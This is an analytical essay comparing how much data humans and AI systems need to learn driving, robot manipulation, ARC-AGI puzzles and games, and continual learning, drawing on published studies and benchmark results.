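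Much of the distance also serves mainly to prove that the cars are safer than human drivers, and a company would need to drive it however quickly its cars had learned. If a car crashes at a rate of *r* per mile, its chance of driving *M* miles without a crash is exp(−*rM*), which falls to 5% when *rM* is about 3. Humans have 4.06 reportable crashes per million miles, so a car would need to drive about 740,000 miles without a crash to show with 95% confidence that it does better. Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so showing the same for deaths would take about 250 million miles without a death.

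A teenager can get a driving licence without this kind of proof. An examiner watches for less than an hour and assumes that someone who can handle a few junctions and a parking space will also cope with a fallen tree. This is reasonable because examiners know a great deal about how people behave. New drivers still crash considerably more often than experienced ones, so a fair comparison with a teenager would count the practice a machine needs to drive as well as a new driver. That is probably less than Waymo needed to achieve its present record.

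Counting a teenager's earlier life as practice narrows the gap further. *The data black hole at the center of AI* claims that, even counting about sixteen years of physical experience, a teenager has used at least three to four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo and Tesla needed. Sixteen years contain roughly 80,000 waking hours. At 25 miles an hour, Waymo's 270 million miles took about 11 million hours, or 135 times as long. At 40 miles an hour, Tesla's 18 billion miles took 450 million hours, or about 5,600 times as long. The paper's estimate therefore fits Tesla's mileage, but Waymo's real driving time is only about two orders of magnitude more than a teenager's waking hours. Including two billion simulated miles would raise that to about three. The companies may not have needed most of these driving hours, so the true gap could be smaller.

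### Thirty hours after a childhood

A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong argued that most of the apparent gap comes from unfair comparisons. A person who takes driving lessons can already judge distance, predict what a cyclist will do and understand an instructor. In the essay's terms, the thirty hours a person spends learning to drive are fine-tuning after almost two decades of pre-training.

Byrnes replied in the comments that the usual comparison was unfair, but that a fair one would still favour the brain. He claimed that no known general learning algorithm would drive as well as a person after the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, followed by 30 hours in real cars with minimal instruction. If one could, he argued, somebody would already have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

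The essayist conceded that researchers still lack a few ideas, especially about how to train a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, so that it helps with new tasks. But he did not expect the missing ideas to look exotic. He thought there was about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, a program that learns video games from little play, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience. Even at an hour a day, two years is about 730 hours, 24 times the thirty hours Byrnes allowed, so the guess is compatible with Byrnes's claim. The two disagree mainly about how much is still missing.

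The essayist attributes the gap in driving mainly to the size of the network in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. A brain has about 150 trillion synapses, nearly 5,000 times as many. A company that must use such a small network has to make up for it with more miles. On this view, a given computer also limits how reliable a car can become, and more driving only brings the car closer to that limit.

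Network size probably explains some of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. If driving followed the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for text, a network of unlimited size would need 29 times less data. That would reduce 20 million miles to about 700,000, which is still more than 700 times a teenager's practice. The saving would be larger for a network trained on even more data for its size. No one has published an equivalent formula for driving, so the question remains open.

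The memory limit also applies only to the car. Researchers could run a larger network on a rack of computers in the back of a lorry, or test it on simulated roads from a data centre. If an algorithm could learn as Byrnes describes, a research group could demonstrate it in either of these ways. So the limit explains why companies build small networks, but not why no one has demonstrated such an algorithm.

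The essayist's point about world models helps his case less than it first seems. He notes that Waymo trains its driving system on billions of simulated miles from a learned world model and that Tesla does something similar. If world models, the best-known candidate for what these systems lack, are already in use and the systems still need so much data, then either world models are not the main thing missing or the current ones are not general enough. His concession about transfer to new tasks suggests the second.

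Byrnes's argument also has a weakness, because "somebody would have done it" is strong evidence only if people have seriously tried. Companies wanted a safe product, and a method that produced an average new driver would have been little use to them. No one has assembled 18 years of varied experience in a form that a machine can learn from, and computers able to train on it may be recent or not yet affordable. Byrnes disagrees that size or computing cost is the obstacle, but did not give his reasons in the exchange.

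### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could run the comparison directly. They would fix a general learning algorithm in advance and give it about 80,000 hours of experience, including video from a moving viewpoint, virtual worlds where it can act, conversation and books. The experience could include riding as a passenger, as teenagers have, but no records of anyone's steering or braking. The learner would then get 30 hours at the wheel with an instructor. It could replay those hours and simulate variations as often as computing power allowed, since only the data must match a teenager's.

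The test should take place on unfamiliar roads, mostly in simulation because new drivers make dangerous mistakes. Newly licensed teenagers would drive the same routes. If the machine matched them, Byrnes's claim would be false for that algorithm, whatever the size of its computer.

The researchers should also repeat the experiment with networks of several sizes, starting with one that fits into 16 gigabytes. If larger networks needed far less driving practice, that would strongly support the essayist's explanation. If they needed almost as much, the algorithm would be the more likely problem. A failure at every size would be harder to interpret, because children choose what to look at and touch. A recording doesn't allow that, and the virtual worlds might be a poor substitute.

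Even with equal experience, the learners would have different priors. Natural selection shaped human vision, attention and the sense of one's own movement, though cars are far too recent for it to have prepared anyone to drive them. Byrnes's claim covers whatever evolution built in, since he compares existing algorithms with the brain as it is.

People make very different forecasts based on the same gap. Byrnes guesses that human-level AI will eventually need only about one gaming graphics card, even for training. Yarrow Bouchard, who also thinks current methods lack something fundamental, concludes that such AI is not close. Both could be right if the algorithm needs little compute but is hard to find.

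### Steering a robot from a distance

People drive ordinary cars every day, so the car itself is clearly good enough for driving. When a robot fails to load a dishwasher, it is less obvious whether the machine or its control is at fault. Remote operation can test this. If a person can load the dishwasher by looking through the robot's cameras and moving its arms with a controller, then the motors, joints and cameras are good enough for that job, and the robot lacks something to send the right commands.

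Patel says that a person can learn to operate any humanoid robot or robot arm remotely within hours. He says there is no vast industry of useful robots because machines learn slowly, and that even millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for complex, open-ended tasks. He cites no evidence for the claim about operators, and the time they need surely depends on the robot and the task. Picking up a cup with a gripper that copies the operator's hand takes little practice, but threading a needle with it might be impossible.

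The argument is stronger than most arguments from the brain because the body stays the same. A remote operator who does a surgeon's work with a metal gripper shows that the gripper is capable of it, which a surgeon working by hand cannot show. The argument applies only to tasks that operators have completed, and at the speed they managed. An operator who needs ten minutes to fold a shirt has not shown that the robot could work fast enough to justify its cost in a laundry. Success with constant human attention also does not show that the hardware would survive years of daily use.

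The operator's few hours of practice also understate how much data it takes to learn to handle objects. People come to the controls after years of using their own hands, and the equipment often lets them move much as they normally would. They already know that a full glass must stay upright and that a drawer may stick. They mostly have to learn how their movements correspond to the robot's, and what its delays and blind spots are. Byrnes's equal-data test would therefore suit robots as well as cars. A learner would get a childhood's worth of general experience and then a few hours with an unfamiliar robot arm.

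Robots can already do some housework in unfamiliar homes. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a network that controlled wheeled robots with two arms as they tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The data included about 400 hours of similar robots doing household tasks in about 100 homes. The network did better in a new home as the team trained it on more homes, and at about 100 it did almost as well as a version trained in the test home itself. The robots still made mistakes, and tidying is only a small part of what a person can do in a room.

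Four hundred hours is only about 20 times the practice of a teenage driver, but those hours made up under 3% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest included recordings from other kinds of robots, and images and text from the web. So these robots, too, started household work with a lot of earlier experience. The result gives some support to the essayist's view that fast learning depends on what the learner already knows, but it does not show that a network could master an unfamiliar arm in an afternoon, as Patel says people can.

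### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. People had expected the reverse, so the observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

His explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so animals are extremely good at both and we don't notice the work our brains do. Arithmetic and formal logic are too recent for selection to have improved people much, so we are slow at them and make mistakes. A pocket calculator beats us partly because we are so bad at long division. On this account, the abilities people find easy are often well optimised, which makes them hard for an engineer to match.

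The paradox described the AI of the 1980s well, but it fits later AI only in part. Recognising objects and following speech are old or fairly old abilities, and networks now do both. Driving also relies on old abilities, such as judging speed and anticipating what others will do, and Waymo's cars outperform the average driver on many city streets. Legged robots can walk over rough ground, often after practising mainly in simulation. Language does not fit a simple version of the paradox either, because it is recent by evolutionary standards, yet engineers struggled with it for decades.

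The paradox still holds for the use of hands. A driver controls little more than direction and speed, and has to avoid hitting anything. Someone cooking has to control more than twenty joints in each hand while constantly touching things that respond differently, such as a tomato, a wet plate and a plastic bag. Small errors in force or position can ruin the task. Animals have been dealing with physical contact for as long as they have had limbs.

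The supply of data, rather than evolution, could explain much of this pattern. People have written trillions of words and labelled millions of photographs, and cars can record every turn of the wheel, but almost nobody records the forces in their fingers as they peel an egg. If scarce data is the main obstacle, robots should improve quickly as companies record more manipulation or learn to simulate it accurately. If Moravec's explanation matters more, handling objects should remain difficult even with as much useful data as driving has now. The results so far don't show which explanation matters more, because the evolutionarily old abilities that machines have mastered are mostly ones for which people collected or simulated plenty of data.

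## Solving unfamiliar games and puzzles

If machines do well mainly where people have collected plenty of data, a puzzle nobody has seen should be hard for them. The AI researcher François Chollet designed a test on this principle in 2019. Each task in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The player must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, which takes a person about 30 seconds. Every task has its own rule, so memorising old tasks should not help.

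A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. Its tasks have rules with several steps and take people about five minutes each. The best score in May 2025 was 3.0%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

### A game without instructions

By then, the foundation that runs these tests had moved on from still pictures to games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents 135 games, 110 of them secret. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but a newcomer sees only coloured shapes and has to experiment to find out which one they control and where it should go. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine rules the player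 learned earlier.

The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, but they do rely on what psychologists call core knowledge. These are basic ideas that children have from an early age, such as that objects hold together as they move, that things fall, and that some objects pursue goals.

To set the human baseline, the foundation tested 414 candidate games on members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, usually for no more than 20 minutes, and earned $5 for each game they finished. A game qualified only if at least two of the ten completed every level. The claim that "humans can solve 100%" of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, though a typical person might fail many of them.

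A machine's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes compared with people:

level score = (human actions / machine actions)²

The human figure for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, so those who gave up don't count. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the median person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A machine that beats the human figure gets a small bonus. Thinking doesn't count as an action for machines or people. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

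The best model at the March 2026 release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A player would get about the same by matching people on the first level of 4 games out of 55 and completing nothing else. The foundation makes first levels easy on purpose, and random play sometimes gets through them. (When the test came out, the baseline was stricter, using the second-best of the ten players, and the best score was 0.37%, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported.)

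### From 0.5% to 99.9%

Scores barely moved at first, then rose very quickly. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives early scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard test | With the provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's figure) |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
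| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The two columns differ in the harness, the software that sends the model each new picture, passes its action to the game and controls what the model remembers. The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes the model wrote. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the reasoning from one move to the next. When the record grows too long, the adapter condenses the older part instead of cutting it off.

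These features matter more than the model's reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. For the standard harness, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists scores of 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 35.2% at "none". The higher score at "none" may arise because a model with private reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which it keeps.

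TNW also criticises the headlines, including its own, that compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because those scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase in about two months.

The adapter is closer than the standard harness to the conditions of the human players, because a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should manage with the standard harness too, and now reports results for both harnesses.

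A harness can also give a model human knowledge of the games. A team at Duke University built a harness around a few public games, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet therefore rules out any harness that contains knowledge of the test, but accepts general settings available to all of a provider's customers. The adapter's features meet that condition.

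With the adapter and at its highest reasoning effort, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The human players cost the foundation $13 to $18 for each game they attempted.

### Why the scores rose

The surrounding software explains only the last rise in scores, from 62.7% to 99.9%. The main candidate explanations for the earlier rise, from 0.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness, are a more general ability to reason and heavy training on similar games.

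The foundation favours general ability as the explanation for these results. It attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, and it calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization". Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in a statement published by OpenAI that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But the foundation does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. It notes that the games are small and predictable, have fixed goals, and lack the open-endedness of the real world.

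The foundation itself suspects that models were heavily trained on puzzles like those in its older tests. A company can have a model invent and solve thousands of similar puzzles, check the answers with a program, and train on the reasoning that succeeded. *ARC-AGI-3* gives some evidence that models had been trained on a lot of ARC material. While solving a grid puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote that green was 3 and magenta was 6. This is the standard ARC colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test.

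To make it harder to train models for the new games, the foundation kept most of them secret and gave those different rules from the public ones, so training on copies of the public games would not be enough. A company could still train a model on thousands of small grid games with hidden rules.

Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private set of puzzle games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on these games than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with the model having been trained on data from similar games, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

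His results are the best evidence against a purely general improvement, because they come from games that the companies could not have targeted. But they cover only Opus 5, and Astra scored so much higher that it may have learned something broader. Testing each new model on games from an unpublished genre would show whether it improves as much there as on the famous test.

A machine's success at a new game still counts if it has practised on similar games, because people also bring a lot of relevant experience. The important question is how well that experience transfers to less familiar games, and psychologists have measured this in people by making parts of it unusable.

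### Taking away what people know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a simple platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and angry pink creatures, picks up a key and reaches a door. They changed how the game looked but kept its layout and shortest solution the same. A different group of 120 people played each version, knowing only that they should finish quickly using the arrow keys.

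| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects shown as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space textured to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the textured space, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
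| Real objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues removed | 20 | 40 |

Knowing what a key is for helps. Nearly everyone went to the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of the 120 people did when both were plain blocks. People lost more time when they could not tell which parts of the screen were objects, or could not assume that things that look alike behave alike.

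The hardest version still had normal gravity and normal controls. In separate versions, the team turned the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, or reversed the arrow keys. Each change alone raised the time to about 3 minutes. When the researchers combined all the changes in one game, they struggled to finish it, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

The 20-minute average is probably too low. Many players quit before the end, even though the team more than doubled the pay, and nobody could play for longer than 30 minutes. Those who finished moved almost at random, and many said they could succeed only by memorising the layout.

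The team also tested a learning program on a smaller game, since the full one was too hard for it. The program needed about 4 million key presses, roughly 1,300 times as many as the 3,000 or so that people needed. Hiding the objects or their meanings made no significant difference to the program, because it had no prior knowledge of them. It slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike, because its type of network does have one prior, which is to treat the same pattern in the same way wherever it appears on the screen.

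Combining results from the two games gives a rough estimate of how much visual knowledge helps people. Losing all the visual cues made people about 11 times slower. With the same slowdown in the smaller game, they would need about 33,000 key presses, still 120 times fewer than the program. Some of their remaining advantage comes from knowledge the experiment didn't remove, such as how gravity works and that a game has a goal. The rest may come from a better way of learning.

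Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, a robot stood near a princess, and rewards were hidden elsewhere. People went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

ARC-AGI-3 removes labels and familiar pictures but keeps objects, gravity and consistent rules, which include the knowledge that people struggled most without. Its human scores show how fast people learn an unfamiliar game in a world that works as they expect. People might do very badly on a game with none of that structure.

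### Building the knowledge in

If people learn games quickly because of what they already know, a program with the same knowledge should learn quickly too. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, tested this by comparing a program called EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple video games. The people saw every object as a plain coloured block.

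EMPA assumes that a game contains different kinds of objects, that some move or chase others, and that things happen when two objects touch. It keeps track of many possible rulebooks and scores each by how well it predicts what happens. Suppose the player touches a red block and dies. Every rulebook in which red is harmless becomes very unlikely, and because EMPA assumes that all red blocks behave alike, it avoids them from then on. It explores by bringing together kinds of objects it has not yet seen touch. To choose its moves, it simulates the game under the most likely rulebook and searches for a route to its goal.

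EMPA's learning efficiency, which combines how many levels it won with how quickly it won them, was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 of the 90 games. DDQN, a well-known neural network method that starts with none of EMPA's knowledge, was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games. In a game about pushing boxes into holes, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while DDQN needed 250,000 steps to win the first two and never won the others.

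EMPA had a lot of help. It received a list of objects and their positions, so it did not have to find them in a picture. It also wrote its rulebooks in the same language used to program all 90 games. With ten kinds of object, that language still allows over 10^37 different games, but these always included the right one or something close to it. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work in a world that fits its assumptions less well.

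Case and Danger applied a similar idea to static puzzles in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026). Their program evolves small candidate programs, guided by hand-written detectors for core knowledge, and uses no neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2, taking 30 seconds per task on an ordinary processor. Some knowledge of this kind evidently takes little computation to use once someone has written it down, but 13% is far below what language models now achieve.

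### Practising inside a learned model

A program can also teach itself the rules of a game by training a world model like the one Waymo uses to simulate driving. Once the model's predictions are good enough, the program can practise in simulation, so it needs less real play.

DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, compresses each picture into a short list of numbers and learns to predict the next list, and any reward, from the current list and the chosen action. It uses these predictions to simulate many short sequences of play, and adjusts its choices to collect more reward in them. It was the first program to find diamonds in the building game Minecraft without human examples. Its first diamond took the equivalent of more than two weeks of continuous play, even though the researchers had made blocks quicker to break. Experienced players can find one in under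 an hour. Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned to simulate Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and practised only in that simulation. It found diamonds without playing the real game during training, though in fewer than 1% of hour-long attempts.

EfficientZero V2 (2024), the program that the LessWrong essayist thought might learn to drive if it were much larger, also plans before each move. It simulates several possible sequences of actions, estimates how well each would turn out and trains itself to choose the actions that come out best. After two hours of play, it beat the standard human score in 15 of 26 Atari games. That score came from players who had also practised for about two hours.

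It failed badly in games where rewards are rare. In a game like the one Dubey and colleagues used, the player earns the first reward only after fetching the key and then reaching the door. A program that starts with random moves may never get there, and then it has no success to learn from. People aim for the key because it looks important, and EMPA does so because it has not touched the key yet.

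Nobody gave the language model Astra a list of objects or a language for rules. It developed its own shorthand for objects, controls and planned moves as it played ARC-AGI-3. In a separate test where it could write and run code, it built a small simulation of each game. For the maze, it began with a program for finding routes, added rules for fighting and for the moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against the screen. Astra acquired the means to do this in training, whereas EMPA's designers had to supply them. Tsividis and colleagues had left open whether machines could get such knowledge from experience alone. Astra shows that a learner can get it without hand-written rules, from a vast amount of human text and other training.

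Its small number of actions therefore shows sample efficiency only on the new game. The count leaves out everything the learner did beforehand, as the figure of thirty hours does for the teenager learning to drive.

### How long "AI cannot" lasts

Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, the ARC Prize Foundation expected that even a machine able to finish the games would need many more actions than people. It now reports that this was wrong for the leading models, which usually play about as efficiently as a person once they have understood a game.

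Other claims became outdated just as quickly. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from March, reports that large language models score below 20% on ARC-AGI-2. That may hold for models that answer without reasoning first, but Gemini 3 Deep Think had already scored 45% the previous November. Alberto made a more accurate prediction in July. He called the 7.8% score on ARC-AGI-3 terribly low by human standards, but said models would master the test by the end of the year if the trend continued. Models using the adapter did so in about two months.

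ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for about five years, ARC-AGI-2 for less than a year and a half, and ARC-AGI-3 for less than six months. These times reflect both progress in AI and the money and effort that a well-known test attracts. They also reflect the designers' choice of problems that machines can almost do, because a test on which every model scores zero cannot rank the models. Designers seldom test abilities that are much further away, so how quickly models master the tests is a poor guide to how soon machines will acquire those abilities.

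Astra's near-perfect score did not carry over to long professional tasks. On 2 November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test of work in 11 fields such as finance, law and chip design, with up to eight hours for each task. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks and Astra 9.6%. Safety filters that block some requests lowered both scores, and Astra came first when the three affected fields were excluded. In law, every model scored zero. To conclude that people can do this work and AI cannot, we would also need to know how many professionals finish the same tasks in eight hours. The tasks are also larger in scale than the games. In finance, for example, a model has to find what it needs among thousands of files.

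## Learning on the job and inventing without a teacher

A professional starting an eight-hour task usually has years of experience in the same job, and the task will make them a little better at the next one. People keep learning this way for decades. Human groups also invented language, science and technology with no earlier example to copy. Claims about what AI cannot do in games and puzzles have quickly been proved wrong, but sceptics' best case still rests on these two human abilities.

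In June 2025, Byrnes made an argument that combined learning on the job with inventing without a teacher. He wrote that no AI could write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. Humans, however, invented farming, computers and rockets with nobody outside humanity to assign tasks or keep the work on course. They did it all with one brain design, which has not changed much since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Byrnes infers that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, runs a learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out. He does not expect language models ever to match it.

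### One brain or many

No single brain did any of this. One of Byrnes's readers remarked that almost everyone in the economy has a manager who assigns tasks and keeps the larger project going, so most people seem to need angels too. Progress was also slow. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old and farming about 12,000, so people with much the same brains as ours did not farm for 96% of that time. Farming then developed from things foragers already did, such as burning land to attract game and encouraging the plants they ate.

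Another critic pointed out that a brain needs years of contact with adults before it can do anything of the kind. He knew of brilliant people with little schooling, but of none who had grown up without human company. (Such children have usually suffered severe neglect, so the lack of culture may not be the only reason.) Byrnes replied that bright, energetic people don't need to be pushed through school, and will teach themselves engineering if they have a library. But a library is full of other people's discoveries, so his reply addresses the need for schooling and not the need for culture. The training he thinks would be enough for a brain-like AI also draws on other people's discoveries, because it includes free access to the whole internet.

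His better answer is Nicaraguan Sign Language. From 1977, new schools in Managua brought together deaf children who had no common sign language. Their teachers tried to teach them spoken Spanish, but the children created a language of their own. *Children Creating Core Properties of Language* (Senghas, Kita and Özyürek, 2004) compared signers who had joined at different times. To describe something rolling down a hill, those who joined later more often used separate signs for the rolling and the downward movement. Earlier signers tended to merge the two, as hearing people do when they gesture. The younger children had added structure that was not in the signing they learned from.

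Nicaraguan Sign Language is the closest observed case of invention without a teacher, but it took a group of children to develop it. A deaf child with no signing partners usually develops a limited set of gestures, known as home sign. Deaf children in Nicaragua brought such gestures to school, and the language became more systematic as new children arrived and learned from older ones.

Hanson's account of the human brain gives culture a larger role. He thinks the brain is general because it contains an unusually large toolbox of mental modules that can connect in many ways. Similarly, bacteria make many more enzymes than any one environment requires, and the surplus makes useful new combinations easier to find. He cites a toy problem in which circuits of logic gates turn four inputs into four outputs. Four gates are enough to produce every possible mapping, but random changes seldom lead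 from one useful circuit to another unless there are more gates, and with sixteen they often do.

On this view, evolution searches for good combinations of mental tools over generations, each person searches during their life, and a culture searches as people copy what works. Hanson suggests that early humans at some point had enough tools to copy one another reliably. Their abilities need not have been remarkable then, but those abilities grew much faster from that point on, although the brain stayed close to that of other primates.

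In the earlier example, natural selection took 69,000 years to spread a single 1% improvement. Teaching can be much faster. If someone finds a better way to make fire, and everyone who knows it teaches one more person each year, about a million people will know it after 20 years.

Copying also loses things. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich modelled a group of *N* people who all try to copy its most skilled member. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α. But copies vary, with a spread β, and now and then a learner surpasses the teacher. In each generation, the group's average skill changes by

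−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

The larger the group, the more skilled its luckiest learner, whom the next generation copies. If α is seven times β, a group of 100 loses 1.8β of skill per generation, while a group of 1,000 people with identical brains gains about 0.5β. Skill holds steady in a group of about 600. Researchers dispute Henrich's main example, the loss of complex tools in Tasmania, and people do not always copy the most skilled person. But the model shows how a skill can depend on how many people are in contact as well as on what each of them can learn.

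Byrnes thinks engineers have to find one fairly simple algorithm, while Hanson thinks they have to find a large collection of tools, which suggests steadier progress. Hanson cites people who function well after losing half their brain, and explains that the remaining tools can combine to do the missing work. These cases fit Byrnes's view equally well, since a uniform sheet of learning tissue could also relearn the lost abilities.

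A single brain is therefore an existence proof only that one learner, given a culture, can keep learning for decades and sometimes add to what it inherited. The evidence that language and science can arise with no example to follow comes from populations of brains, and science took them most of human history. Byrnes can accept this, because he writes about groups of people and groups of machines. But it means that engineers would also need many copies of the learner, some way for the copies to pass on what they find, and an environment that rewards discovery.

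### Why a deployed model stops learning

Continual learning is the ability to improve with experience from one task to the next while keeping earlier skills. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a test of this ability, describes a learner by two things: its parameters θ, and the material *s* that it stores outside them. Experience can change either or both:

(θ, *s*) → (θ′, *s*′).

Learning mostly changes a person's brain itself, which corresponds to θ, but in a deployed language model θ normally stays fixed and only *s* changes.

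Companies have practical reasons for this. Millions of customers use the same parameters, so a change that helps one customer could make the model worse for another or reveal private information. Companies also test a model before release, and those tests would no longer apply if the model changed afterwards. Separate parameters for each customer would be expensive to store and run.

Another reason is technical. Training a network on something new can erase what it learned before. This effect, called catastrophic forgetting, has been known since 1989. A network with two parameters can show it. Suppose the output is *w*₁ times the first input plus *w*₂ times the second. In task A, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 4. The network has learned *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = 2, so it gets this right.

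Now it trains on task B, where the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 5. The second input is zero, so *w*₂ has no effect on the error and gradient descent doesn't change it. Gradient descent raises *w*₁ to 5, which solves task B but changes the network's output on task A to 7.

The network could have learned both tasks, since *w*₁ = 5 and *w*₂ = −1 would solve them together, but training on B alone did not favour that solution over others that solve only B. The usual remedy is to mix old examples in with the new ones. Other methods penalise changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks, or leave the old parameters alone and add a few new ones. People forget too, but someone who learns Spanish at forty does not lose their English. One influential theory is that the brain first stores new experiences in a separate region, the hippocampus, and then gradually replays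 them to the cortex, mixed with older memories.

AI systems work around fixed parameters in three ways. The simplest is a long context, in which the harness records everything that has happened and shows it to the model again at each step. Nothing is lost until the record outgrows the space available. The second is to keep notes, which are shorter. The model writes down what it has learned and reads it back later, as a patient with amnesia might, but anything it can't put into words is lost. The third is retraining, in which the company collects new data and releases a new version of the model months later. Unlike what a brain learns, what the model learns from one customer's work can then reach every copy at once.

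A model's notes to itself can make its performance worse. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had a model repair faulty code over 12 rounds and save instructions for itself. An instruction that helped with one family of problems could hurt with another. When the model saw only the notes for the family it was working on, it scored 0.063 higher on average than with all its notes, and 0.055 higher than with no new notes. It therefore did very slightly worse with all its notes than with no new ones.

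The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a more worrying result, from a study in which a model kept rewriting and condensing its own notes. The notes helped at first, but they helped less as the rewriting went on, and eventually the model did worse than with no memory. The accumulated rewriting caused the decline, rather than any one bad note.

### How well machines learn from experience

A high score on a series of tasks does not show that a system learned anything during it, since the system may have been good at the tasks from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by running every system twice, once with its memory and once with a fresh start for each problem. They define the gain as

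(score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

If a system scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%.

In one of the six tasks, the system answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. A system that works this out early can answer later questions with far fewer searches. Halfway through, the database's layout changes, and some of what the system has learned becomes false.

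The largest gain across the six tasks was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 given only a full record of its past work. Systems with special memory software mostly did worse. One that maintained a playbook of lessons cost twice as much to run and gained 8.6%. Asawa and colleagues often saw systems keep relying on an early wrong conclusion after feedback had contradicted it. On three tasks, including poker, even the best system learned almost nothing. The tests used models from April 2026 or earlier and included no human players, so we don't know how much a person would have gained.

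*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) did include people. It uses 20 text games, written for the study, whose hidden rules often defy common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Players play each game five or ten times and can use what they learned in earlier rounds. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game. The table shows improvement as the average score in the last two or three rounds minus the average in the first two or three, on a scale where the top reference score is 100.

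| Player | Best round | Average round | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Best three students in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 | +18.9 |
| Best five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |
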